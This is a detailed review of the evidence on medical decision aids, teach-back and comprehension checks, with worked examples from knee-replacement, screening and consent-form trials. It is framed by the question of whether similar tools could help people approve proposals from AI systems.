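# Patient decision aids, teach-back and comprehension checks: how far they raise lay understanding, and whether similar tools could help people approve AI proposals

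## What are decision aids, teach-back and comprehension checks?

Patient decision aids, teach-back and comprehension checks are methods for helping lay people understand a medical choice before they make it. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool that states a decision, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the user work out what matters to them. In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words what they have just heard, corrects any gaps and asks again. A comprehension check is a set of scored questions that tests whether a person has understood what they were told. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* covers 209 studies of decision aids and 71 different decisions. It is the 2024 edition of a review from Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials. Anyone who must approve a proposal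 from a better-informed party, including an AI system, is in a position much like the patient's.

### Why disclosure alone falls short

Consent to treatment is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to and is free to choose. They need to know the options (including doing nothing), the possible benefits and harms of each, and what will probably happen if they refuse. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes*, a trial protocol, describes an informed choice as one that is based on the best current evidence, reflects the person's own values, and is made without deception or coercion. By that definition, good information is necessary for an informed choice but not sufficient.

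Doctors traditionally met the requirement through disclosure, in which they explained and the patient listened and then signed. Patients often misunderstand or forget much of the explanation. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, cite a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but 57% of patients could state it correctly. They also cite a survey in which 75% of surgeons thought they communicated well and 21% of their patients agreed, though it measured satisfaction, which is less direct evidence about understanding. In studies of advice about medicines and diet, patients accurately recalled less than half of what they heard.

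Written information does not fix this by itself. *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* (Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues, 2011) reports a Canadian trial with patients considering a joint replacement, nearly all of them for a knee. One group of 66 received only the hospital's standard booklet. About a week later, they answered factual questions by telephone and got 54% right on average. Although 49 of the 66 already preferred surgery, only 29 knew that fewer than 5 patients in 100 have a serious complication within three months of the operation, and 25 said they were not sure.

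The hospital wrote the booklet for people who were going to have the operation, and may not have meant it to cover these facts. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) use this difference in purpose to distinguish ordinary health education, which explains a condition and its treatment in general terms, from a decision aid, which prepares someone for a particular choice. A decision aid supplements the clinician's advice without replacing it.

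Choices of this kind are common because medical decisions often have no single best answer. The same review cites an analysis of 3,000 treatments that classed only 11% as clearly beneficial. Half had insufficient evidence, and another 7% required a trade-off between benefits and harms. Replacing an arthritic knee involves such a trade-off, and two people with the same X-ray can reasonably decide differently.

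### One decision, three tools

Healthwise's *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016) is a decision aid for this choice, a booklet from a nonprofit publisher of health information. (England has a newer official one, NICE's *Decision support tool* (2024).) The reader first marks which way they are leaning, then looks at drawings of the joint and the operation, and then comes to the central pages, which set the options side by side. In shortened form they run like this:

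| | Knee replacement | Treatment without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| What it involves | Major surgery, a short hospital stay, several weeks of physical therapy. About 11 in 100 people need the knee replaced again | Any mix of exercise, weight loss, physical therapy, pain medicines, injections, braces and so on |
| Pain relief | About 80 in 100 have less pain and can do more | Works well for some people, perhaps less well than surgery if the arthritis is severe |
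| Risks | 3 to 4 in 100 have a serious complication within 3 months, such as an infection, blood clot or heart attack | Generally fewer. Waiting too long can make recovery from a later operation harder |
| Recovery | 2 to 3 months to usual activities, 6 to 12 months in full | Most activities continue, as far as the pain allows |

Only the surgery column contains numbers. A reader learns that 80 in 100 people get relief from an operation but has no figure for exercise or injections to compare it with. This may be because there is little evidence on those treatments, which vary widely, but it means the reader has to compare a number with a verbal description.

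A page on values follows the facts. The reader rates from 0 to 10 how important it is to relieve the pain, to stay active, to avoid surgery, to avoid long-term pain medicine and to avoid a long recovery, and can write in other reasons. Then they mark again which way they lean. The booklet contains no recommendation, which is typical. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, these tools do not advise people to choose one option over another. The 2017 reviewers excluded trials of material designed to obtain consent to a recommended option. That exclusion matters for any comparison with AI, because a system that asks for approval has usually picked an option already.

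Teach-back can follow a booklet but doesn't need one. In this invented exchange with the knee patient, the figures come from Healthwise. The surgeon finishes explaining and says, "I've thrown a lot at you. How would you describe this operation to your wife tonight?" The patient answers that it will get rid of the pain, that there is a small risk of infection, and that he will be back to normal in a couple of weeks. He is right about the infection but wrong about the pain and the recovery time. The surgeon goes back over only those two points, telling him that about 80 people in 100 have less pain afterwards, so about 20 do not, and that most people need two to three months to get back to their usual activities. She asks him to try again, and he says, "It'll probably help, but for one in five it doesn't, and I should plan on a couple of months." He still hasn't mentioned refusing the operation,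 so she asks what he thinks would happen if he left the knee alone. He says it would get steadily worse. She tells him that symptoms can come and go and do not always worsen, that other treatments help many people for a long time, and that a very long wait could make a later operation harder to recover from. She stops once he has put that into his own words.

If she had asked "Do you understand?" at the start, he would have said yes. Talevski and colleagues define teach-back as a loop in which the clinician clarifies each misunderstanding and checks again until the patient can correctly recall the information. Nobody keeps a score, and the clinician judges what counts as a good enough answer. She can correct only the errors she thinks to ask about.

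A comprehension check measures understanding with scored questions instead of relying on the clinician's judgement. Sepucha and colleagues built one with eight knowledge questions and a set of ratings of the patient's goals, which together take about five minutes. The questions cover what usually happens to the pain over time without surgery, how many months pass before most people return to their usual activities, and, out of 100 people who have the operation, about how many will have less pain when walking and about how many will have a serious complication within three months. In other questions, the patient picks out the true complications from a list that includes migraine, which is not one. Each question is worth one point, divided equally where it has several parts. "I am not sure" earns nothing, and the total is converted to a percentage.

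Test writers can disagree about which answers are right. Healthwise accepts "2 to 6 months" for the return to usual activities in the short quiz at the back of its booklet, while Sepucha and colleagues accept "3 to 9 months" and mark "1 to 2 months" wrong. A patient who answers two months would be marked right by Healthwise but wrong by Sepucha and colleagues. It also isn't sensible to expect a score of 100%. The doctors and nurses who took the Sepucha test averaged 78%, and the team dropped a ninth question, on imaging, because only 43% of them got it right. The team also acknowledge that the questions cover key facts and do not test higher-level comprehension, so a patient could know every number and still not see how they bear on his own life.

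The Healthwise quiz is more a way of learning than a test, because readers can turn back to the comparison pages when they are unsure. In teach-to-goal, a clinician or researcher repeats a comprehension check, explaining the missed points each time, until the person reaches a set score.

### How trials measure the result

Most decision-aid trials compare people who used the aid with people who had usual care, meaning general information or only the normal consultation. The most common measure is the knowledge score, the share of factual questions answered correctly. Reviewers convert these scores to a scale of 0 to 100 so that they can combine results from different tests.

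In the knee trial, patients who received a decision aid as well as the hospital booklet averaged 68%, while those who received only the booklet averaged 54%. The mean difference is the gap between these averages, here 14 points. Its 95% confidence interval, 8 to 21 points, is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. A wider interval means a less precise result.

Accurate risk perception is a narrower measure than knowledge. It is the proportion of people whose estimate of an outcome's probability falls within the range scored as correct in the trial. On the question about serious complications, 45 of the 61 patients with the aid chose the right range (74%), compared with 29 of the 66 without it (44%). The risk ratio is one group's proportion divided by the other's, here about 1.7, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. "Risk" here means the chance of getting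 the answer right.

The outcome closest to the purpose of consent is the informed values-congruent choice, which a person makes with adequate knowledge and which matches what they say matters to them. It is also the hardest to measure, and Stacey and colleagues note in their 2017 review that researchers have no gold standard for it. In *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, Reder and Kolip (2017) measure it by combining a woman's knowledge, her attitude to screening, and whether she intends to attend or does attend.

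Sepucha and colleagues used a statistical model to measure whether patients' choices matched their values. The model predicted surgery from the goal ratings of 382 patients who had already decided for or against a joint replacement. A patient counted as matched if they had the operation and the model gave it a probability above 50%, or if they did not have it and the probability was 50% or less. 73% of patients matched. But the weight of each goal was estimated from what patients as a group did, so someone with unusual priorities can count as a mismatch even if they chose exactly what suits them.

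"Adequate" knowledge also needs a cut-off, which researchers set by convention. *A targeted decision aid for the elderly to decide whether to undergo colorectal cancer screening* required 10 right answers out of 15. For the knee test, Sepucha and colleagues suggest 68%, the average score of patients who had seen the aid. That benchmark reflects how much patients know after using a good aid, not how much they need to know to make the decision.

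Decisional conflict is the feeling of being uninformed, unclear or torn about a choice. *The effectiveness of a web-based decision aid for patients with hip osteoarthritis* describes the usual scale, which has 16 items on whether people feel informed, clear about their values, supported, certain, and satisfied that they are making an effective choice. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more conflict. According to the 2017 review, scores of 25 or below are associated with following through on a decision, and scores above 38 with delaying it. Because the scale relies on self-report, a patient can score as well informed and still be very wrong about the complication rate.

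Reviewers who pool many trials use a scheme called GRADE to rate their certainty in each result as high, moderate, low or very low. High means that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate, and very low means that the estimate is very uncertain. The rating is separate from the size of the effect, so a small effect can have high certainty. When studies differ too much to pool, some reviewers instead count how many found a statistically significant effect, but this "vote count" doesn't show how large the effect is.

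### What the standards ask of a decision aid

A decision aid can also mislead, by leaving out an option or presenting one too favorably. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are meant to limit that risk. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report the current version in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, after a vote by 202 patients, policy makers, researchers and clinician researchers from 26 countries. It has seven qualifying criteria, which a tool must meet to count as a decision aid; ten essential criteria, which guard against biased decisions; and 54 enhancing criteria, which are desirable.

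Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) list the qualifying criteria for a patient decision aid in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*. The aid must describe the condition, state the decision, identify the audience, list the options (including "wait and see" where relevant), give the benefits and harms, and ask which of those matter most or describe what living with the consequences is like. The knee booklet does this on its central pages.

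Of the ten essential criteria, three apply only to screening tests. The other seven require the developers to:

- base the aid on the best available evidence, where possible evidence that applies directly to the people who will use it;
- give complete citations to that evidence;
- present the good and bad features of the options in a balanced way;
- describe how potential users took part in the design;
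- state clearly where the money to develop the aid came from;
- give a production or publication date;
- explain the policy for updating it, in the aid or in a supporting document.

The funding rule requires only disclosure. A company that makes artificial knees could pay for an aid about knee replacement and still meet that criterion if the aid plainly names the company. The stricter criteria, all in the enhancing tier, ask that no funding come from anyone who stands to gain or lose by the patient's choice, that neither the authors nor their affiliations have such a stake, and that the aid state the authors' credentials.

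Version 5.0 moved the criterion for describing the uncertainty around probabilities from essential to enhancing. Some aids fail to describe it. NHS Scotland's *Osteoarthritis of the knee*, for example, assessed an Australian knee aid against a similar checklist and marked the entry for stating uncertainty "Not met". Evidence that an aid works, for instance that it helps patients know their options, is also only enhancing, as is field testing with people who have low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information, including numbers). An aid can therefore meet every essential criterion without anyone having checked that its readers understand it.

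Many aids do not meet even the essential criteria. The Healthwise booklet is dated but has no citations, funding statement or update policy, though some of these may exist in supporting documents. In *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support*, Newcombe, Politi and colleagues scored 30 aids from the 2009 Cochrane review against an earlier version of the criteria. Twenty-five met all the qualifying criteria, and three met the proposed standard for certification.

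## How much do decision aids improve knowledge, risk perception and choice?

Many aids fall short of the standards, but people who use one still tend to know more afterwards than people who don't. The best estimate of the difference comes from the 2024 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues, which pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Its search ran to March 2022, and about half of the trials were new since the 2017 edition.

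*Evidence Profile Q1*, a breakdown of the review's data by the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario, shows that 106 of these trials took place in the United States. Paper aids were the most common kind (89 trials), followed by websites and computer programs (70), and most of the rest used video or a mixture of media. The most common single topic was treatment for heart and circulatory disease, with 22 trials. Screening for bowel, prostate and breast cancer together accounted for 44, and nine trials dealt with joint replacement.

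Every trial compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information about the condition, a lay summary of a clinical guideline, an assessment of the person's own risk, a placebo, or nothing. A placebo here means information on an unrelated topic, such as seat belts in RNAO's example. Because some comparison groups received no relevant information, the pooled results partly measure the value of having any at all.

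As in 2017, the reviewers left out material meant to obtain consent to a single recommended option. They also left out trials of hypothetical choices, so the participants had a real decision to make.

### The main results

Three of the review's outcomes bear most closely on whether people understood their choice:

| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Trials (people) | Certainty |
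|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score, 0 to 100 | 55.6 | 67.5 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 281 per 1,000 | 532 per 1,000 | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Informed values-congruent choice | 295 per 1,000 | 481 per 1,000 | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |

Stacey and colleagues call the gains in knowledge and risk perception large. On a ten-question test, the 11.9-point gain in knowledge is a little over one more right answer, which takes the average person from between five and six right to between six and seven. Nearly twice as many people got the probabilities right with an aid, which looks more impressive, but 468 in every 1,000 people who used one still got them wrong.

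We can compare these results by calculating how much of the shortfall under usual care an aid removes. The average person's knowledge score is 44.4 points short of full marks with usual care, and an aid raises it by 11.9 points, or about 27% of the shortfall. For risk perception, 719 people in 1,000 are wrong with usual care, and an aid corrects 251 of them, about 35%. For informed values-congruent choices, the gain is 186 out of a possible 705, about 26%. On each measure, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the shortfall remains.

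Full marks may be the wrong target, since doctors and nurses who took the same test as patients in the Canadian knee trial averaged 78%. Patients who had the aid scored 14 points higher than the booklet group, which closed 30% of the 46-point gap to full marks and more than half of the 24-point gap to the clinicians' average. The pooled 27% is also measured against full marks, and would probably be higher if measured against clinicians' scores.

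### Why the figures do not multiply

A pooled risk ratio is an average of the ratios in the separate trials, so it need not equal the ratio between the two groups' average proportions. This is why the table shows 532 rather than 545 (281 times 1.94), and 481 rather than 516 (295 times 1.75).

An average ratio can overstate how much decision aids increase informed choice. *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) cites two trials of screening aids. In one, the aid raised the proportion of people who made an informed choice from 2% to 10%, a ratio of 5. In the other, it raised the proportion from 49% to 74%, a ratio of about 1.5. Weighting the trials equally, the average proportion is 25.5% without an aid and 42% with one. The average ratio, taken on the logarithmic scale that reviewers use, is about 2.7. Multiplying 25.5%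 by that ratio gives roughly 70%, far above the actual average of 42%. The first trial raises the average ratio substantially, even though its aid increased informed choice by only eight percentage points.

The estimates also depend on how the trials are weighted. Stacey and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial and gives small trials more influence than their size alone would. RNAO also lists the raw counts. In the comparison groups, 930 of 3,859 people (24%) had an accurate perception of risk, compared with 1,810 of 3,937 (46%) who used an aid. For informed values-congruent choices, the counts were 1,247 of 4,517 (28%) in the comparison groups and 2,199 of 4,860 (45%) with an aid. By these counts, an aid removes 29% of the shortfall in risk perception and 24% of the shortfall in choice. RNAO also gives a slightly higher average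 knowledge score for usual care, 58.6, which would raise the 27% for knowledge to 29%. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the difference between knowledge and risk perception.

### How far to trust the averages

The trials' results for knowledge vary much more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between trial results that reflects real differences rather than luck, is 92%. The narrow interval around the average gain of 11.9 points, from 10.6 to 13.2, shows how precisely the reviewers know the average across very different aids, decisions and comparison groups. Because the trials differ so much, the effect of a new aid could fall outside that range.

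The reviewers rated their certainty as high. According to RNAO, they chose not to mark the evidence down for inconsistency because the trials mostly pointed in the same direction, even though the size of the effect varied. Some variation is unsurprising, since aids are complicated interventions and usual care varies too. The high rating is reasonable for the claim that aids raise knowledge, but it gives much less support to a claim about how far any particular aid will raise it.

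The conduct of the trials is also a concern, since 34 of the 209 had at least one feature that put them at high risk of bias. Excluding such trials changes the results little. The gain in knowledge becomes 12.1 points, and the risk ratio for accurate risk perception becomes 1.99. But the reviewers could not judge blinding (whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid) in 161 trials because the reports gave too little detail. In 100 trials, they could not tell whether the researchers had reported all their outcomes. Excluding the high-risk trials therefore cannot correct a weakness that most of the others may share.

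Blinding is hard in these trials. People know whether they have read a booklet on knee surgery, and they may read it more carefully if they suspect it is the one being tested. An interviewer who knows which booklet a person received may unintentionally help them answer. Factual questions reduce this bias, since an answer such as "about 80 in 100" is right or wrong whoever asks. Questions about feelings and attitudes are more prone to it.

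The evidence for choice is the weakest of the three. Cochrane rates it as moderate because only 21 of the 209 trials measured this outcome. RNAO adds that the reviewers found signs of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may never have been published. If so, the true risk ratio is probably below 1.75.

### Bowel screening for people with little schooling

The meaning of "informed choice" depends heavily on how researchers score it, and a pooled ratio hides this. Smith and colleagues describe their bowel screening trial in enough detail to follow the scoring from start to finish.

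Researchers recruited 572 people aged 55 to 64 from disadvantaged areas of New South Wales, Australia. None had a qualification higher than a trade certificate or the certificate for four years of secondary school. Everyone received a home kit that tests for traces of blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. One group also received the government's standard booklet. Two other groups received a decision aid, an illustrated booklet with a DVD, and one of these also received a list of questions to take to a doctor. Only one person used the list with a doctor, and the two decision aid groups had similar results, so the researchers combined them.

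The aid showed readers what would happen to 1,000 people like them over ten years, with and without screening, and included a worksheet on what mattered to them. The government booklet mentioned a reduction in the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third". It had a bar chart of bowel cancer deaths among Australian men and women, but no worksheet and no diagram of how screening would change outcomes for 1,000 people.

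Two weeks later, interviewers gave people a knowledge test by telephone. Four of the 12 marks were for concepts, such as the fact that screening can raise a false alarm or miss a cancer. The other eight were for knowing roughly how many people in 1,000 die of the disease, how many deaths screening prevents (a few), and how many people have a false alarm (a few hundred). Six marks counted as adequate knowledge. The interviewers also measured each person's attitude to taking the screening test on a scale from 6 to 30, and the researchers split the group at the median, counting scores of 27 or more as positive. At three months, they checked laboratory records to see who had used the kit. An informed choice required adequate knowledge and behavior that matched attitude, meaning either a positive attitude and a completed screening test or a negative attitude and no test.

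By that rule, 34% of the people with the aid made an informed choice, against 12% of those with the government booklet. The gap of 22 percentage points is large for a booklet and a DVD that fewer than half of the aid group watched. The full breakdown shows where it came from:

| | Decision aid (357 people) | Government booklet (172 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge, behavior matched attitude (informed choice) | 120 (34%) | 20 (12%) |
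| Adequate knowledge, no match | 80 (22%) | 12 (7%) |
| Inadequate knowledge, behavior matched attitude | 92 (26%) | 88 (51%) |
| Inadequate knowledge, no match | 65 (18%) | 52 (30%) |

The two rows in which behavior matched attitude total 59% with the aid and 63% without it, so the aid did not make people any more likely to act in line with their attitudes. The whole gain in informed choice came from more people passing the knowledge test. That gain still has some value, because an attitude based on a mistaken idea of the benefits is a poor guide to what someone wants. But the trial provides no evidence that the worksheet helped people discover their values and then act on them.

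The aid group's advantage in knowledge was almost entirely in numbers. On concepts, the two groups scored 3.57 and 3.53 out of 4, and both had improved by about the same amount since the start. On numbers, the aid group averaged 2.93 out of 8 and the booklet group 0.58. A person with full marks for concepts still needed two marks for numbers to pass, and the government booklet gave its readers little chance of earning them.

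Decision-aid trials are often criticised for using knowledge tests that follow the aid's own content, and the criticism applies here to some extent. A group that has read the answers will do better than one that has not. The result is still useful because the researchers drew on the UK General Medical Council's guidance about what people ought to know before screening, which covers false results as well as screening's ability to prevent deaths. Someone who knows that screening cuts deaths by a third, but not that this means a few people in 1,000, cannot weigh the benefit against a few hundred false alarms. The result suggests that a booklet with the relevant numbers teaches some of them to people with little schooling, and that a booklet without them does not. Even with the aid, 44% of people failed a test with a pass mark of 50%.

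When Smith and colleagues raised the pass mark from 6 to 9 out of 12, the gap in informed choice between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. The scoring of attitudes is more of a problem. The study split attitudes at the median, so it classed a score of 26 out of 30 as "negative", although the middle of the scale is 18. If a person with that score took the test, the choice counted as a mismatch. In the aid group, 51 people had adequate knowledge and a "negative" attitude but completed the test, compared with nine in the booklet group. If all of them were really in favor, the proportions with an informed choice would be 48% in the aid group and 17% in the booklet group.

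Of the 341 people who eventually took the test, 232 had already taken it when the interviewer rang to ask about their attitude. Some of them may therefore have reported an attitude that fitted what they had just done.

People's own impressions reflected little of this. Everyone in the booklet group who answered the question called the information clear, and 97% called it helpful, yet only 19% had adequate knowledge. The two groups were equally satisfied with their decisions and almost equally confident in them. In the booklet group, 52% felt fully informed, so at least about a third of the group felt fully informed but lacked adequate knowledge.

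### Breast screening with a stronger comparison

The government booklet was a weak comparison, and the interviewers in the bowel trial inevitably knew which participants had received which material. Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, dealt with both problems by giving every participant a decision aid. Few researchers choose such a demanding comparison. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (2026), a meta-analysis of trials with cancer patients, still allows a waiting list as a control.

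The researchers studied overdetection, which is when mammography finds breast cancers that would never have caused trouble and women go through treatment they did not need. Most women don't know that this can happen. The researchers randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50, also in New South Wales, to one of two aids. Both gave figures for the deaths that screening prevents and for false alarms, but only one explained overdetection and gave figures for it. Neither the women nor the interviewers knew which version a woman had.

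Interviewers telephoned the women about three weeks later. They found that 29% of women with the fuller aid had adequate knowledge, compared with 17% of those with the shorter one. An informed choice again required adequate knowledge and a match, this time between a woman's attitude to screening and her intention to be screened. By that definition, 24% of women with the fuller aid and 15% of those with the shorter one made an informed choice, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 14).

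This 9-point difference is well short of the 22 points in the bowel trial. The comparison is loose because the decisions, tests and participants differ, but we would expect a smaller effect if weak comparison groups account for part of the gains in other trials. The women did not know which aid they had, so the difference is unlikely to come from enthusiasm or from a helpful interviewer. Any question about overdetection still favored the women who had read about it, but the trial was meant to test whether women would take in an unfamiliar and rather awkward fact from a printed page and use it.

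Whether the women made an informed choice depends on the scoring. When Hersch and colleagues required only conceptual knowledge, 50% of the women with the fuller aid made an informed choice, compared with 19% of the others. Also requiring numerical knowledge halves the proportion who count as informed, even though the women and interviews are the same.

There is no neutral way to choose between the two scores. Most decisions probably don't require exact figures, but a woman who thinks overdetection happens once in a million screenings has not understood the drawback, even though she knows it exists. The sensible requirement is a rough sense of size. Each trial behind the pooled figure of 481 informed choices per 1,000 set its own threshold for knowledge.

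### Effects on what people choose

In both Australian trials, people who knew more were less inclined to be screened. In the bowel trial, 59% of those given the aid used the kit, against 75% of those given the government booklet. These figures come from laboratory records, so they are hard to dispute, whatever the interviewers knew. In the breast trial, 74% of women given the fuller aid intended to be screened, against 87% of those given the shorter one, though intentions may not match attendance. *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) reports a fall in attendance in a large French trial with women aged 50 to 74.

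Decision aids do not always change whether people attend screening. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* describes a trial in six Italian breast screening programs, which compared an interactive website with a standard online brochure. With the website, 38% of women knew about overdetection, against 25% with the brochure, and 44% made an informed choice, against 37%. Attendance was almost the same, at 84% with the website and 83% with the brochure. Fewer than half of the 2,119 women completed the study, so the figures for informed choice are less reliable than they look. Smith and colleagues note that most earlier screening aids had no effect on participation either. One video aid raised participation from 23% to 37%, but it offered a choice between tests and apparently did not mention the option of having none.

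What people believed beforehand may partly explain this. Smith and colleagues point out that bowel screening was new in Australia and lacked the years of publicity given to breast screening, so opinions were easier to shift. They also suspect that the phrase about one third in the government booklet inflated its readers' enthusiasm. If so, the 75% was too high, and the aid removed a distortion.

Bekker (2010), in *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial published alongside the bowel trial, warned that uncritical acceptance of such initiatives may do more harm than good. If "a few" deaths prevented per 1,000 people screened for ten years means three, and the people the aid deterred would otherwise have kept taking part, then 160 fewer participants per 1,000 people invited would mean roughly half a death more over the decade. One person may reasonably accept such a tiny risk to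 avoid false alarms and follow-up tests, but in a program that invites a million people it amounts to nearly 500 deaths. No trial of a decision aid can settle the underlying disagreement about whether a screening program exists to prevent as many deaths as possible or to let people decide for themselves.

Smith and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which people "consider an offer". The provider recommends screening, explains why, and makes it easy to ask for the evidence or to decline. The person judges whether the recommendation is trustworthy, without having to assess the research alone. This is closer than using a decision aid to approving a plan that someone else has drawn up. However, the person needs separate grounds for trusting the recommendation, which the knowledge tests in these trials do not measure.

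### Who decides, and how people feel about it later

Decision aids shift control towards the patient. Based on RNAO's counts, the clinician made the decision for 23% of people with usual care and 15% of those with an aid, while the patient made it for 45% and 55%. In both groups, about 36% shared the decision with their clinician. These percentages come from overlapping sets of 20 to 23 trials and don't quite add up to 100, but the pattern is clear enough. It doesn't quite fit the common description of decision aids as tools for shared decisions.

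Not everyone wants that much control. At the start of the bowel trial, about four in ten people wanted to decide alone. By the end, at least nine in ten in each group said they had done so, presumably because the kit came by post and no doctor was present.

People who use an aid also feel better informed and clearer about their values. On the decisional conflict scale, the average score for feeling uninformed was 31.6 out of 100 with usual care, and an aid lowered it by 10 points. An aid lowered the score for feeling unclear about one's values by about 8 points.

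Decision aids hardly change regret. When researchers measured it 6 to 24 months after the decision, people with usual care averaged 15.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and people with an aid scored 1.2 points lower (confidence interval from 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher). Stacey and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that aids do no harm. It is little evidence of whether aids help, because regret was low even without them, and a person who never learned about an option has no reason to regret passing it up.

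Decision aids add little time to consultations. Consultations in which the clinician and patient used an aid together lasted 1.5 minutes longer. When patients used the aid beforehand, the consultation was about 3 minutes shorter on average, but this estimate is based on 420 people and is compatible with anything from 8 minutes shorter to 2 minutes longer.

Cochrane found no trial that measured whether people got the health outcomes they had said they preferred, and too few that examined whether people stuck with the option they chose.

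### Recent trials in ordinary clinics

Newer evidence suggests that the pooled gain is easier to obtain in a study than in routine care. *A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* (2026) includes a 2020 Malaysian trial that enrolled 60 men with prostate cancer. Correct answers rose from 9.2 to 11.3 out of 23 among men given a translated and locally adapted booklet, and from 9.7 to 10.2 among those given usual care. The improvement was statistically significant only in the booklet group, but the two groups finished about one question apart, and the men with the booklet still got fewer than half of the answers right.

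A more basic problem is that patients may not look at the aid. *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* (2026) reports on a larger American trial in ten cancer clinics that serve many disadvantaged patients. Every clinic began with usual care and switched, at a randomly chosen time, to sending patients a web-based aid about their options for surgery. Only 44% of the patients in the aid phase looked at it. Patients in the two phases did not differ in knowledge, although those who had reviewed some information from any source knew more.

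Some patients never open the aid, which probably explains much of the difference from the Cochrane average. In the bowel trial, 78% of the people given the aid said they had read the whole booklet, but the researchers admit that they may have felt obliged to because they expected a telephone interview. Patients in an ordinary clinic expect no such interview, and after a new cancer diagnosis they have many other things to think about.

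Patients in the aid phase knew no more about their surgery than those who had usual care, yet they felt better informed. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had reviewed any information. The clinics may have explained more once they had an aid to offer, or patients may have found it reassuring to know that the information was available.

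## How much depends on the way information is written and shown?

Many people who read the information they receive still can't follow it. Consent forms for medical research are an extreme case. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) note in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that the forms for the large Covid-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words. The average form requires the reading level of an American 11th grader (about 16 or 17 years old), while 54% of American adults read below the level of a sixth grader (about 11 or 12).

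### One consent form in three lengths

Emanuel and colleagues took a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. They made a 14-page version by cutting repetition, replacing hard words, shortening sentences, putting the risks into tables and adding timelines of the clinic visits. They also wrote a three-page version, adapted from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024. They randomly assigned 334 adults from a national survey panel to read one of the three versions online, imagining that they were patients who might join the trial. Everyone then answered the same 14 questions.

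| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31% | 68% | 57% |
| Answered correctly on randomization | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| Found the form too long | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93% | 96% | 96% |

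Readers of the medium form got 11.1 out of 14 answers right, compared with 9.2 for readers of the long form. This gain of 13.6 percentage points is slightly larger than the average gain from a decision aid (11.9 points), even though the medium form was only an edited version of the long one and contained much the same facts.

Readers of the short form did no better overall than readers of a form five times as long, and the gap between their scores (65.7% and 69.3%) could easily be chance. The two forms seem to have failed for different reasons, though. The long form covered everything, but its readers missed much of it. The short form's readers did much better than the long form's on the drug's most common risk, and on randomization they were close to the medium group. They did worse than the medium group on three other questions, and 14.5% of them wanted to know more about the study's procedures,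 against 2.9% of the long form's readers. The most likely explanation is that the short form made a few important points clearly and said too little about the rest.

The medium and short forms have almost the same reading level, and both use tables and timelines, so the difference between them comes mainly from how much they contain. The long and medium forms differ in length, wording and layout, so comparing them can't show the effect of any one of these alone. A 21-page form in plain English might have done as well as the 14-page one. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that the plain language and the tables matter more than the length.

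The setting was artificial in ways that affect the scores. A timer on each page discouraged people from skipping ahead. They could not turn back, consult the form during the test or ask anyone questions, and they knew that the researchers would test their comprehension. The study compares the three documents well because nothing else differed between the groups, but it is a poor guide to how much real participants understand, since they can take the form home, reread it and question the staff. The closed-book test probably also exaggerates the long form's weakness, because it partly measures memory, and a real participant who forgets a detail on page 17 can look it up. Emanuel and colleagues accept that a conversation with staff might remove the differences between the groups altogether.

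They used healthy volunteers because researchers rarely get to test one form unaltered in real trials. Ethics committees often insist on adding their own standard wording, which averages 463 words at an 11th-grade level.

It is less clear whether the rewriting helped the people who most needed help. Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither raised nor lowered comprehension among less educated and minority participants. Among people with no more than a high school education, only 36 read the medium form and 44 read the long one, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

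About 95% of participants felt well informed, whichever form they read. Among those who read the long form, at least 62% must have felt well informed but been unable to name the drug's most common risk.

### Does video help?

In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a video to a long consent document helps. The participants were 1,535 people deciding online whether to join a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University. Everyone received an 11-page text, and three of the four groups also received a video of about 13 and a half minutes. The three videos used the same script but different presenters: a doctor, an actor playing a patient, and an animation.

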